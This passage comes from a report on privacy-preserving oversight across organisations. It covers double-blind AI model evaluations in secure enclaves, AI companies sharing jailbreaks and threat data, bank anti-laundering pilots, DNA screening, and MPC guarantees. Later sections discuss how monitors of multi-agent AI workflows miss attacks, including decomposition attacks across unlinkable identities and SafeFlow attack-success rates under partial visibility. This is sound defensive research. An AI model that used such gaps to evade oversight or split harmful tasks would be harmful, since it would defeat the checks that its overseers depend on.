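Most of the evidence on these methods comes from artificial data or from tests inside one company. A few institutions have tried to check something across an organisational boundary, using their own staff and lawyers and sometimes data they wanted to protect. None of these trials involved AI agents working for several organisations. The AI cases concern recommendation systems on online platforms, language model testing, and the exchange of threat information between AI companies. Banks and DNA manufacturers have faced similar problems.

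### Letting outsiders query a platform's records

In 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Governments and online platforms responded with the Christchurch Call, a joint commitment to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. They also promised to review whether algorithms steer users towards such content. Outside researchers could hardly study this without access to user data and trade secrets.

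*OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes the work of the non-profit of that name, which develops PySyft, open-source software that lets researchers query data they can't see. In a project that ended in November 2023, four outside researchers used PySyft to get statistics about LinkedIn's and Dailymotion's logs of users' interactions with their recommender systems. The researchers could write their programs using made-up data with the same structure, then send the programs to a server that the platform controlled. Each platform set a differential privacy budget, which the software enforced. The researchers received noisy statistics without seeing any entry in the logs.

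OpenMined boldly concluded from this that companies could no longer cite privacy, security or intellectual property as "legitimate barriers" to outside scrutiny of their AI systems. Its later summary, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs*, says, slightly more carefully, that companies can't use these reasons as "conclusive excuses".

The pilot shows that two willing platforms could answer outsiders' questions without handing over their logs. It is much weaker evidence that platforms can protect their intellectual property this way. Differential privacy limits what an answer reveals about one user, but it doesn't hide how the recommender system behaves overall, which the company may consider a trade secret. The platform can protect that only by refusing the question. Neither account gives the size of the privacy budget or the number of questions the platforms refused, describes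 a check that the logs were complete, or reports whether the algorithms promoted extremist content.

At the time, nobody could use the software on private data without OpenMined's help. OpenMined has also worked with the research group EleutherAI to let outsiders query a non-public dataset for training language models. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, that project was mainly a demonstration of the method.

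### Testing a secret model with secret questions

OpenMined's next trial, in 2024, was a model evaluation governed jointly by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a plan in which Anthropic would keep its model secret, AISI would keep its test questions secret, and only the researcher who started the test would receive the result. Both organisations reviewed and signed the test program, then encrypted their material and sent it to a TEE with an Nvidia H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud.

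Nothing in this trial was secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The trial therefore couldn't show whether either organisation would trust the system with something valuable, but it did measure how long it took to reach an agreement. With everyone on the same call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the other 96% of the time working out and approving what to run.

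A test in 2026 used real secrets. Google DeepMind held the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, ran the test and judged the answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

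Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the general procedure:

1. One party starts a TEE and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the TEE off, but no other privilege.
2. Both parties check the attestation.
3. Each party uploads its confidential material and its program. It may black out parts of the program that contain trade secrets, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
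4. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's program and approves the run.
5. The TEE runs the test and sends the result to the recipients they have agreed on.

The third step didn't work as planned. Gemini's program used Google's own functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore accepted a set-up in which it couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts were harmless.

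The evaluators had to trust Google in other ways. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask, Messing and colleagues base the security of a TEE on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. The TEE used Intel TDX, which researchers with physical access to a server have broken in attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop, and Google has physical access to its own servers.

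Even so, the pilot improved on earlier practice. Evaluators previously relied on contracts and on Google's commitment not to log their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). With a TEE, the prompts are much less likely to end up in training data by accident. An evaluator who suspects deliberate cheating would get less reassurance. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives the model's scores or describes a step for confirming that the tested model is the one Google's customers use.

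Both evaluations were pilots, and Google and its partners want to extend the method to models that need many GPUs. In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined, announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The results are meant to inform voluntary standards.

### How AI companies warn one another

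Leading AI companies already exchange threat information regularly through an industry non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. All its members signed a voluntary agreement to do so in March 2025. Defining what the companies would share took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The pilot group consists of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, each of which has its own records of attacks and test results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information that they may share:

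- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards),
- threats, such as suspected attackers and their methods, and
- worrying capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

Recipients may use the information only for listed purposes related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards or detecting misuse.

After the first year of the exchange, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things. It says this helped them make their models safer, but gives no figures. The Forum now plans to try the exchange with AI companies that aren't members.

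In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In this practice, a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, in breach of the provider's terms. Each provider sees only the requests it receives, so sharing information could reveal a campaign that targets several of them. It isn't clear how this fits the 2025 agreement, because the published categories don't mention distillation.

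The Forum appears to rely mainly on trust and contracts. It calls information sharing "heavily trust-dependent" and mentions "legal and technical" infrastructure for confidential exchange, but it names no cryptographic method for comparing records without revealing them. Microsoft's BinaryShield fingerprints serve a similar purpose within one company, but the Forum doesn't report using anything like them. Encryption may well protect the information in transit, but the recipient can still read it.

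Sharing the full text of a jailbreak can teach defenders more than reporting that two fingerprints match. But each company shares only what it is willing to let its competitors read. If a member reports nothing, the others can't tell whether it has found nothing or is withholding something.

### Finding money launderers across banks

In Project Aurora, the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, tested ways to detect money laundering that runs through several banks and countries. The aim was to identify the launderers and the links between them. The data were artificial and represented more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries, according to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

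The team first tried to rely on homomorphic encryption, but the encrypted data became too large to handle. It then encrypted only personal details and account identifiers, and added noise to the payment data before they left the bank. Central systems analysed the protected data for one country or for all six. In other arrangements, countries or individual institutions trained a shared detector through federated learning. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) gives these results:

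| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, with fixed rules | about 25% | – |
| One central system per country | about 60% | close to 80% |
| One central system per country, with federated learning between countries | about 70% | over 75% |
| Federated learning between institutions | slightly under 70% | 40% |
| One central system for all countries | about 75% | 80% |

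The 25% is calculated from the report's statement that the best arrangement found three times as many launderers as banks working alone with fixed rules. Other multiples in the report don't fit this figure. For example, it says national systems combined with federated learning found "almost twice" as many, but 70% is 2.8 times 25%.

The banks working alone also used fixed rules, while the joint arrangements used machine learning, so some of the improvement would probably have been possible without any sharing. Federated learning between institutions helped each of them find more launderers, but it could miss the links between them. Losavio and colleagues found a similar weakness in their federated detectors.

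*Project Hertha*, a later project by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, suggests a smaller benefit. It looked at the operator of a national payment system, which already sees payments between all banks but knows less than the banks do about their customers. The operator would look for suspicious patterns and warn the banks concerned. It wouldn't need private data from them, though they would have to report whether the warnings were right.

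The artificial data covered 1.8 million accounts, 308 million payments and 2,000 laundering schemes. Every method flagged 1% of accounts. The banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts and the operator alone found 39%. With the operator's warnings, the banks found about 49%, a relative improvement of 12%. For types of laundering absent from the detectors' training data, the improvement was 26%. If 1% of accounts in the test data were illicit, as in the training data, about half of the flagged accounts still belonged to innocent customers.

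Neither project tested its methods on live payments. In July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub announced a second phase on its *Project Aurora* web page. This phase was meant to include trials under real conditions, and it began with a call for case studies and a workshop planned for that October.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order want to refuse requests for dangerous viruses. But a customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and a public list of dangerous sequences could help someone cause harm. SecureDNA, a free screening service, uses a method similar to the private set intersection design in which a secret key turns entries into random-looking labels. Several servers each hold part of the key. The manufacturer learns whether the order matches a known hazard without revealing the sequence to the servers.

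Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) used the system described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* to screen 67 million base pairs of DNA that manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China had produced. Organisations can agree on what to check more easily here than in most oversight of AI agents, because every DNA order is a string of the same four letters and the check looks for matches with a list.

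### Who may ask, and who may refuse?

*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer who led work on an earlier OpenMined platform, draws on interviews and workshops with AI companies, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023. It reports that the main difficulties were organisational. Even when the protection worked, participants struggled to interpret the guarantees and see how the system would enforce their rules. One prototype let the parties discuss each proposed computation and vote on it. After the 2024 trial, participants asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

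*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the usual PySyft workflow, in which a researcher proposes a question and the model's owner must approve it. The owner can therefore block a question that would extract a secret, but also one that would merely be embarrassing. In the evaluations with TEEs, both sides had to approve the program, so either could prevent the test.

A company can also refuse to take part. In September 2026, Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Both organisations had taken part in the 2024 trial. A TEE can protect a model during a test, but it can't oblige a company to submit one. All of OpenMined's pilots depended on the companies' consent.

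Inconsistent data formats are a more mundane problem. Project Aurora's artificial data had a uniform structure, but real banks collect and store payment data in different ways. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that these differences would make detection less accurate, and recommends common standards, including ISO 20022, an international format for payment messages. Most descriptions of known laundering methods are also free text, which software can't easily use. Formats are less of a problem with language models, because many accept text through a standard interface. PySyft also lets each party provide a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.

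OpenMined's summary of the platform project says that extensive legal review was unnecessary because researchers could not see the raw data. But the report on the 2026 evaluations, which several OpenMined staff co-wrote, says the main bottleneck is the human effort needed for legal agreements and code review. The difference may reflect the stakes, since leaking Gemini's parameters would harm Google far more than releasing a few noisy statistics would harm a platform.

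Banks face stricter legal limits. The BIS Innovation Hub lists data protection, bank secrecy, competition law and possible claims for defamation or damages. Banks may also break the law by disclosing that they have reported a suspicious transaction ("tipping off"). Encryption doesn't remove all these problems. Encrypted personal data may still count as personal data, because someone with the key can link them to an individual. Project Aurora left open who would receive the alerts, and Project Hertha excluded legal questions.

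Competition law is a particular concern when AI companies share information, because they are rivals. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its exchange to comply with antitrust rules, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to keep those rules from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Sharing information about distillation may be more delicate than sharing jailbreaks, since it helps the companies protect their commercial position as well as their models' safety.

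## Which guarantees survive when no single checker sees everything?

According to Wu and Gong's proof for Distributed Sentinel, separate checks on divided records can catch every violation that a central checker with all the records would catch. This holds if the rules are written down, the labels reach the right sidecar, and new facts never turn a block into a permission.

The proof doesn't cover rules that exist only in ordinary documents or in people's heads. Wu and Gong consider this restriction strong but realistic. The proof also doesn't cover rules with exceptions that depend on another silo's records. Suppose customer data may leave the company only if the customer has agreed, and only the sales department records such agreements. Marketing's checker finds no agreement and blocks a message that a central checker would allow. In this case the separate checks are stricter than the central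 one, so they stop harmless work but don't miss a violation.

### A breach that no silo contains

The three firms can break their joint spending limit of 100 by spending 125 in total, even though each firm's own checks pass. Any two firms that compared their figures would also miss the breach, because the three possible pairs add up to 75, 85 and 90. This happens even though the limit appears to meet all three conditions. Each firm can write the limit into its records, labels can travel with every purchase, and further spending never brings the total back under the limit.

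The proof fails here because it assumes that a silo containing the rule can also detect the breach. That holds for Titan, because the research department's records contain both the project and its restriction, and marketing's query supplies the audience. But in this case, no firm's records contain the total. Merging labels doesn't help, because it combines their restrictions without adding up any amounts. The claim therefore holds only for breaches that a single silo can detect given the agent's intended action. To detect other breaches, the parties have to combine their facts, for example with MPC.

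Wu and Gong's benchmark includes 40 violations in which harmless pieces of data combine into something sensitive, and Distributed Sentinel blocked 38 of them. This is weak evidence that separate checks can find such breaches, because the program appears to have had access to every step of a workflow. The published code excerpt collects the data categories from all the steps before it makes a decision.

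### How much does partial sight cost?

In practice, some labels may not be passed on. In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a system where several agents divide a task. SafeFlow labels sensitive data and risky actions, and passes the labels on when one agent hands work to another. It holds back irreversible steps, such as sending data outside, until a validator has examined the whole chain.

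On four benchmarks of harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 69.3% of the time without a defence and 12.7% of the time with SafeFlow. When only three of the seven labels could pass from one agent to the next, attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time. The agents also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks (88.7%, down from 90.6%), and the false alarm rate rose from 5.9% to 6.3%.

Dai and colleagues also varied how much evidence SafeFlow could use to infer each step's purpose. With only local evidence, it connected the sensitive data to the risky action in 63.5% of the harmful workflows, and 25.4% of attacks succeeded. When it could use everything that had happened earlier in the chain, the figures were 89.2% and 12.4%.

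Partial visibility was therefore much better than none, at least in this setting. But SafeFlow ran inside a single system that recorded every event, and one validator made the final decision. The experiment covered missing labels but not false labels attached by a rival organisation.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, show that a monitor that can't link requests from the same actor must either miss attacks or wrongly block more requests. The remedies they name include reliable links between identities.

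### What happens when parties collude or walk out?

Because no two of the three firms can detect the breach together, all three have to take part in the joint computation. Its guarantees then depend on how many of them are corrupt, which means that they cheat or secretly work together against the others. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of MPC protocols, distinguish two settings:

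- **Honest majority.** The protocol tolerates corruption of fewer than half of the parties, so one out of three or two out of five.
- **Dishonest majority.** The protocol can tolerate corruption of all parties but one. It usually needs more messages, and its costs tend to grow faster as more parties join.

If firms A and C belong to the same corporate group, a protocol that assumes an honest majority gives firm B no guarantee, but one that tolerates a dishonest majority still hides B's figure during the computation.

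It is harder to guarantee that everyone gets an answer. Most protocols stop when they detect cheating, so a party that wants the check to fail can make it fail repeatedly. That party may also learn the result first. *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (2024) uses a common definition of security that allows corrupt parties to receive their output and then choose which honest parties get none. For example, Firm C could learn that the group is over the limit and disconnect before A and B find out.

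Some protocols guarantee that every party receives the result, but only if most of the parties are honest. De Viti and colleagues note that researchers have proved this guarantee impossible when half or more of the parties may be corrupt. Two organisations that don't trust each other therefore can't have this guarantee without outside help.

*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which several servers do the computation and a third party judges accusations of cheating. Everyone trusts the third party to follow the protocol. If an accusation is correct, the third party releases a key that lets the other servers recover the cheater's share and continue without restarting. This works as long as at least two servers are honest. If only one is honest, the protocol stops, because releasing everyone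 else's shares would let that server reconstruct the secret inputs.

If a protocol with "identifiable abort" stops, the honest parties learn who at least one of the cheaters is. *SLIDE* (2026), which assumes that most parties are honest, sometimes identifies only a pair of parties in dispute. It never identifies an honest party as a cheater and never puts two honest parties in dispute, so at least one member of the pair must be corrupt. An overseer would still have to find out which one. Every failure has to expose a new cheater or a new pair, so the cheaters can't disrupt the computation forever.

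These protocols identify parties that break the protocol's rules, which are separate from the policy being checked. No protocol will identify a firm that enters a false figure and then follows every step. A firm that refuses to start the check hasn't broken the protocol either, so the organisations need a separate agreement to cover refusals. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) recommends deciding in advance what happens when a service needed for a check is unavailable. The parties might refuse the action, quarantine it, or allow it for a limited time and record what was missing.

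### Harms that nobody wrote a rule for

A joint check covers only what the parties have agreed to check for. Wu and Gong say their system can miss new kinds of violation, and suggest adding a detector for unusual data flows. SafeFlow has a fixed list of labels, so to cover a new risk, someone has to add a label before the system runs, along with the evidence that should trigger it and a rule for blocking or releasing the action. Going from four labels to fourteen reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22.1% to 8.9%, but raised the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.4%.

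The guarantees of divided oversight are strongest for harms that somebody has already described. People looking for unknown problems often begin without a precise question. They read a sample of records, notice something odd and follow it up. Predicates are badly suited to this because the parties have to approve a new question for each new idea. Private summaries such as Urania's can reveal a widespread pattern that nobody expected, but they tend to miss rare ones.

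### What does an investigator need to see?

When marketing's sidecar blocks the Titan e-mail, someone may want to know whether the research department was right to object. The project may already be public, or the software may have confused it with another one. In Wu and Gong's user study, 75% of participants wanted the system to block unclear cases and escalate them rather than allow them by default. But a person can hardly judge an escalated case if all they receive is a "no".

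Keeping the answer narrow still makes sense, because most recipients don't need the background. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a protocol for recording compliance decisions about transactions, gives a payment partner the decision, its current status, and proof that it belongs to the transaction in question. The partner receives no identity documents or reports of suspicious activity. When the decision is based on restricted data, the partner can verify the record of the decision but not the source behind it.

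Narrow answers also limit the damage from false alarms, which were common in the test of Distributed Sentinel. If every alarm had given access to the underlying records, one department could have read another's secrets by causing enough alarms.

After an incident, though, a yes-or-no answer may not settle what happened. Li and Xia describe a dispute in which a customer's log shows that its agent's action was blocked, while the service provider's log shows that the action took effect. A reviewer who saw only the customer's final verdict would have to accept one party's account. To resolve the dispute, the reviewer needs the original authorisation, both sides' decisions, the time any permission ended, and evidence from the affected system.

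Li and Xia would let different recipients see different parts of the record. Each disclosure lists the fields it leaves out, so a recipient can object that it has received too little or too much. A party that disputes a record identifies it, gives reasons and evidence, and states the remedy it wants and a deadline. The decision states who made it and how to appeal, and the disputed record stays on file. Li and Xia also warn against letting one body both manage an incident and make the final ruling, since this can create a conflict of interest.

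The proposal is a design without a prototype, and it depends on at least one independent source of evidence. If all the accepted sources collude, no independent evidence is left to settle an appeal. Still, it seems the right way to reconcile the two demands, because routine checks can stay narrow if the parties agree beforehand who may see more when something goes wrong, and how much.

### Opening the records in steps

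Singapore's banks already widen disclosure in steps, using legal rules instead of cryptography. Their platform, COSMIC, started with six large banks. The country's financial regulator, MAS (2024), says a bank may share information about a customer only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows defined "red flags". According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, a bank can then ask another bank for information, offer information unasked, or place the customer on a watch list.

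According to Global Compliance News (2021), these steps would become progressively more demanding under the original proposal. A bank would have to share information without being asked once a customer's behaviour crossed a higher threshold. To put the customer on the watch list, it would also have to report them to the authorities and decide to end the relationship. Every participating bank would then check the list for its own current and prospective customers.

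Customers get some chance to respond. Linklaters' *MAS consults on FI-FI Information-Sharing Platform for AML/CFT* explains that the proposal required banks to ask customers for an explanation, since red flags can have innocent causes. But MAS tells only the banks what the flags and thresholds are, to keep criminals from avoiding them. MAS also considered it inadvisable to inform people on the watch list, according to The Straits Times' *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*. A customer can therefore explain an odd payment when the bank asks, but can hardly contest an undisclosed listing.

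Other schemes use cryptography to delay disclosure:

- **Sealed footage.** *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) describes cameras that look for violence. An alarm encrypts and stores the footage instead of showing it to anyone. Opening it takes approval from a set number of people, each of whom protects a share of the key. A false alarm therefore exposes nobody automatically, but enough colluding members can open any recording. Requiring more approvals makes collusion harder and slows the response.
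- **Sealed allegations.** *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) reviews systems that divide confidential accusations among independent parties and reveal them only when enough matching ones arrive. Researchers have built working prototypes. This helps when each accuser is afraid to be the first, but a single well-founded accusation stays sealed.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that applies a similar idea to the identities of AI agents. The system, whose launch was planned for the third quarter of 2026, links each agent to a verified person or organisation without revealing that identity to the services the agent uses. The State Information Center knows which pseudonymous reference belongs to an agent, and the Ministry of Public Security knows whose identity the reference stands for. To trace an agent, a legal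 authority has to compel first one agency and then the other to disclose its record, and only this authority combines the two answers.

The split protects against a leak or a curious employee at either agency, but not against a state that compels both, because the barrier between them is legal, not cryptographic. He and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that run the system, acknowledge this limit. They also point out that a person harmed by an agent can find out who is behind it only through the legal process. A trace leads to the registered owner, who may be a front for somebody else.

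The system gives the traced person little chance to object, because neither agency notifies them. An outside body can't easily review the tracing either. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently join the two logs into a full record, because whoever did so could also identify people. He and colleagues regard this as a partial conflict between privacy and auditability. An oversight body with the power to compare both logs might ease the conflict, but it would be a checker that sees everything.

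### What each method still guarantees

All four methods require trust, but in different things. Gopalakrishna compares the zero-knowledge gateway with Proof of Execution, a system in which a protected recorder signs a record of each action. Proof of Execution requires trusting the recorder, while the gateway requires trusting that the committed value is the true one.

| Method | Whom the participants must trust | What the check establishes | If parties collude | If a party refuses | If an input is false |
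|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated check | Each party's software and record-keeping | Each silo's answer to the question | They can approve one another's violations | The asking party must block the action or take the risk | The verdict may be wrong without any sign of it |
| MPC | Enough of the other parties; the number depends on the protocol | The correct result for the figures entered | Above the tolerated number, inputs can leak and the result can be wrong | Most protocols stop, sometimes after one party has seen the result | The calculation is correct but uses the wrong figure |
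| Zero-knowledge proof | The source of the committed value and whoever sets the predicate | The committed value satisfies the predicate | The prover and the source can commit to a false value | No proof arrives, so the checker can refuse the action | The proof is valid but concerns a false value |
| TEE | The chip maker, whoever has physical access, and those who reviewed the program | The approved program produced the output | An operator that helps someone break the hardware can expose all records and forge attestations | The operator can switch the machine off, and a party can withhold its records | The approved program treats the false record as true |
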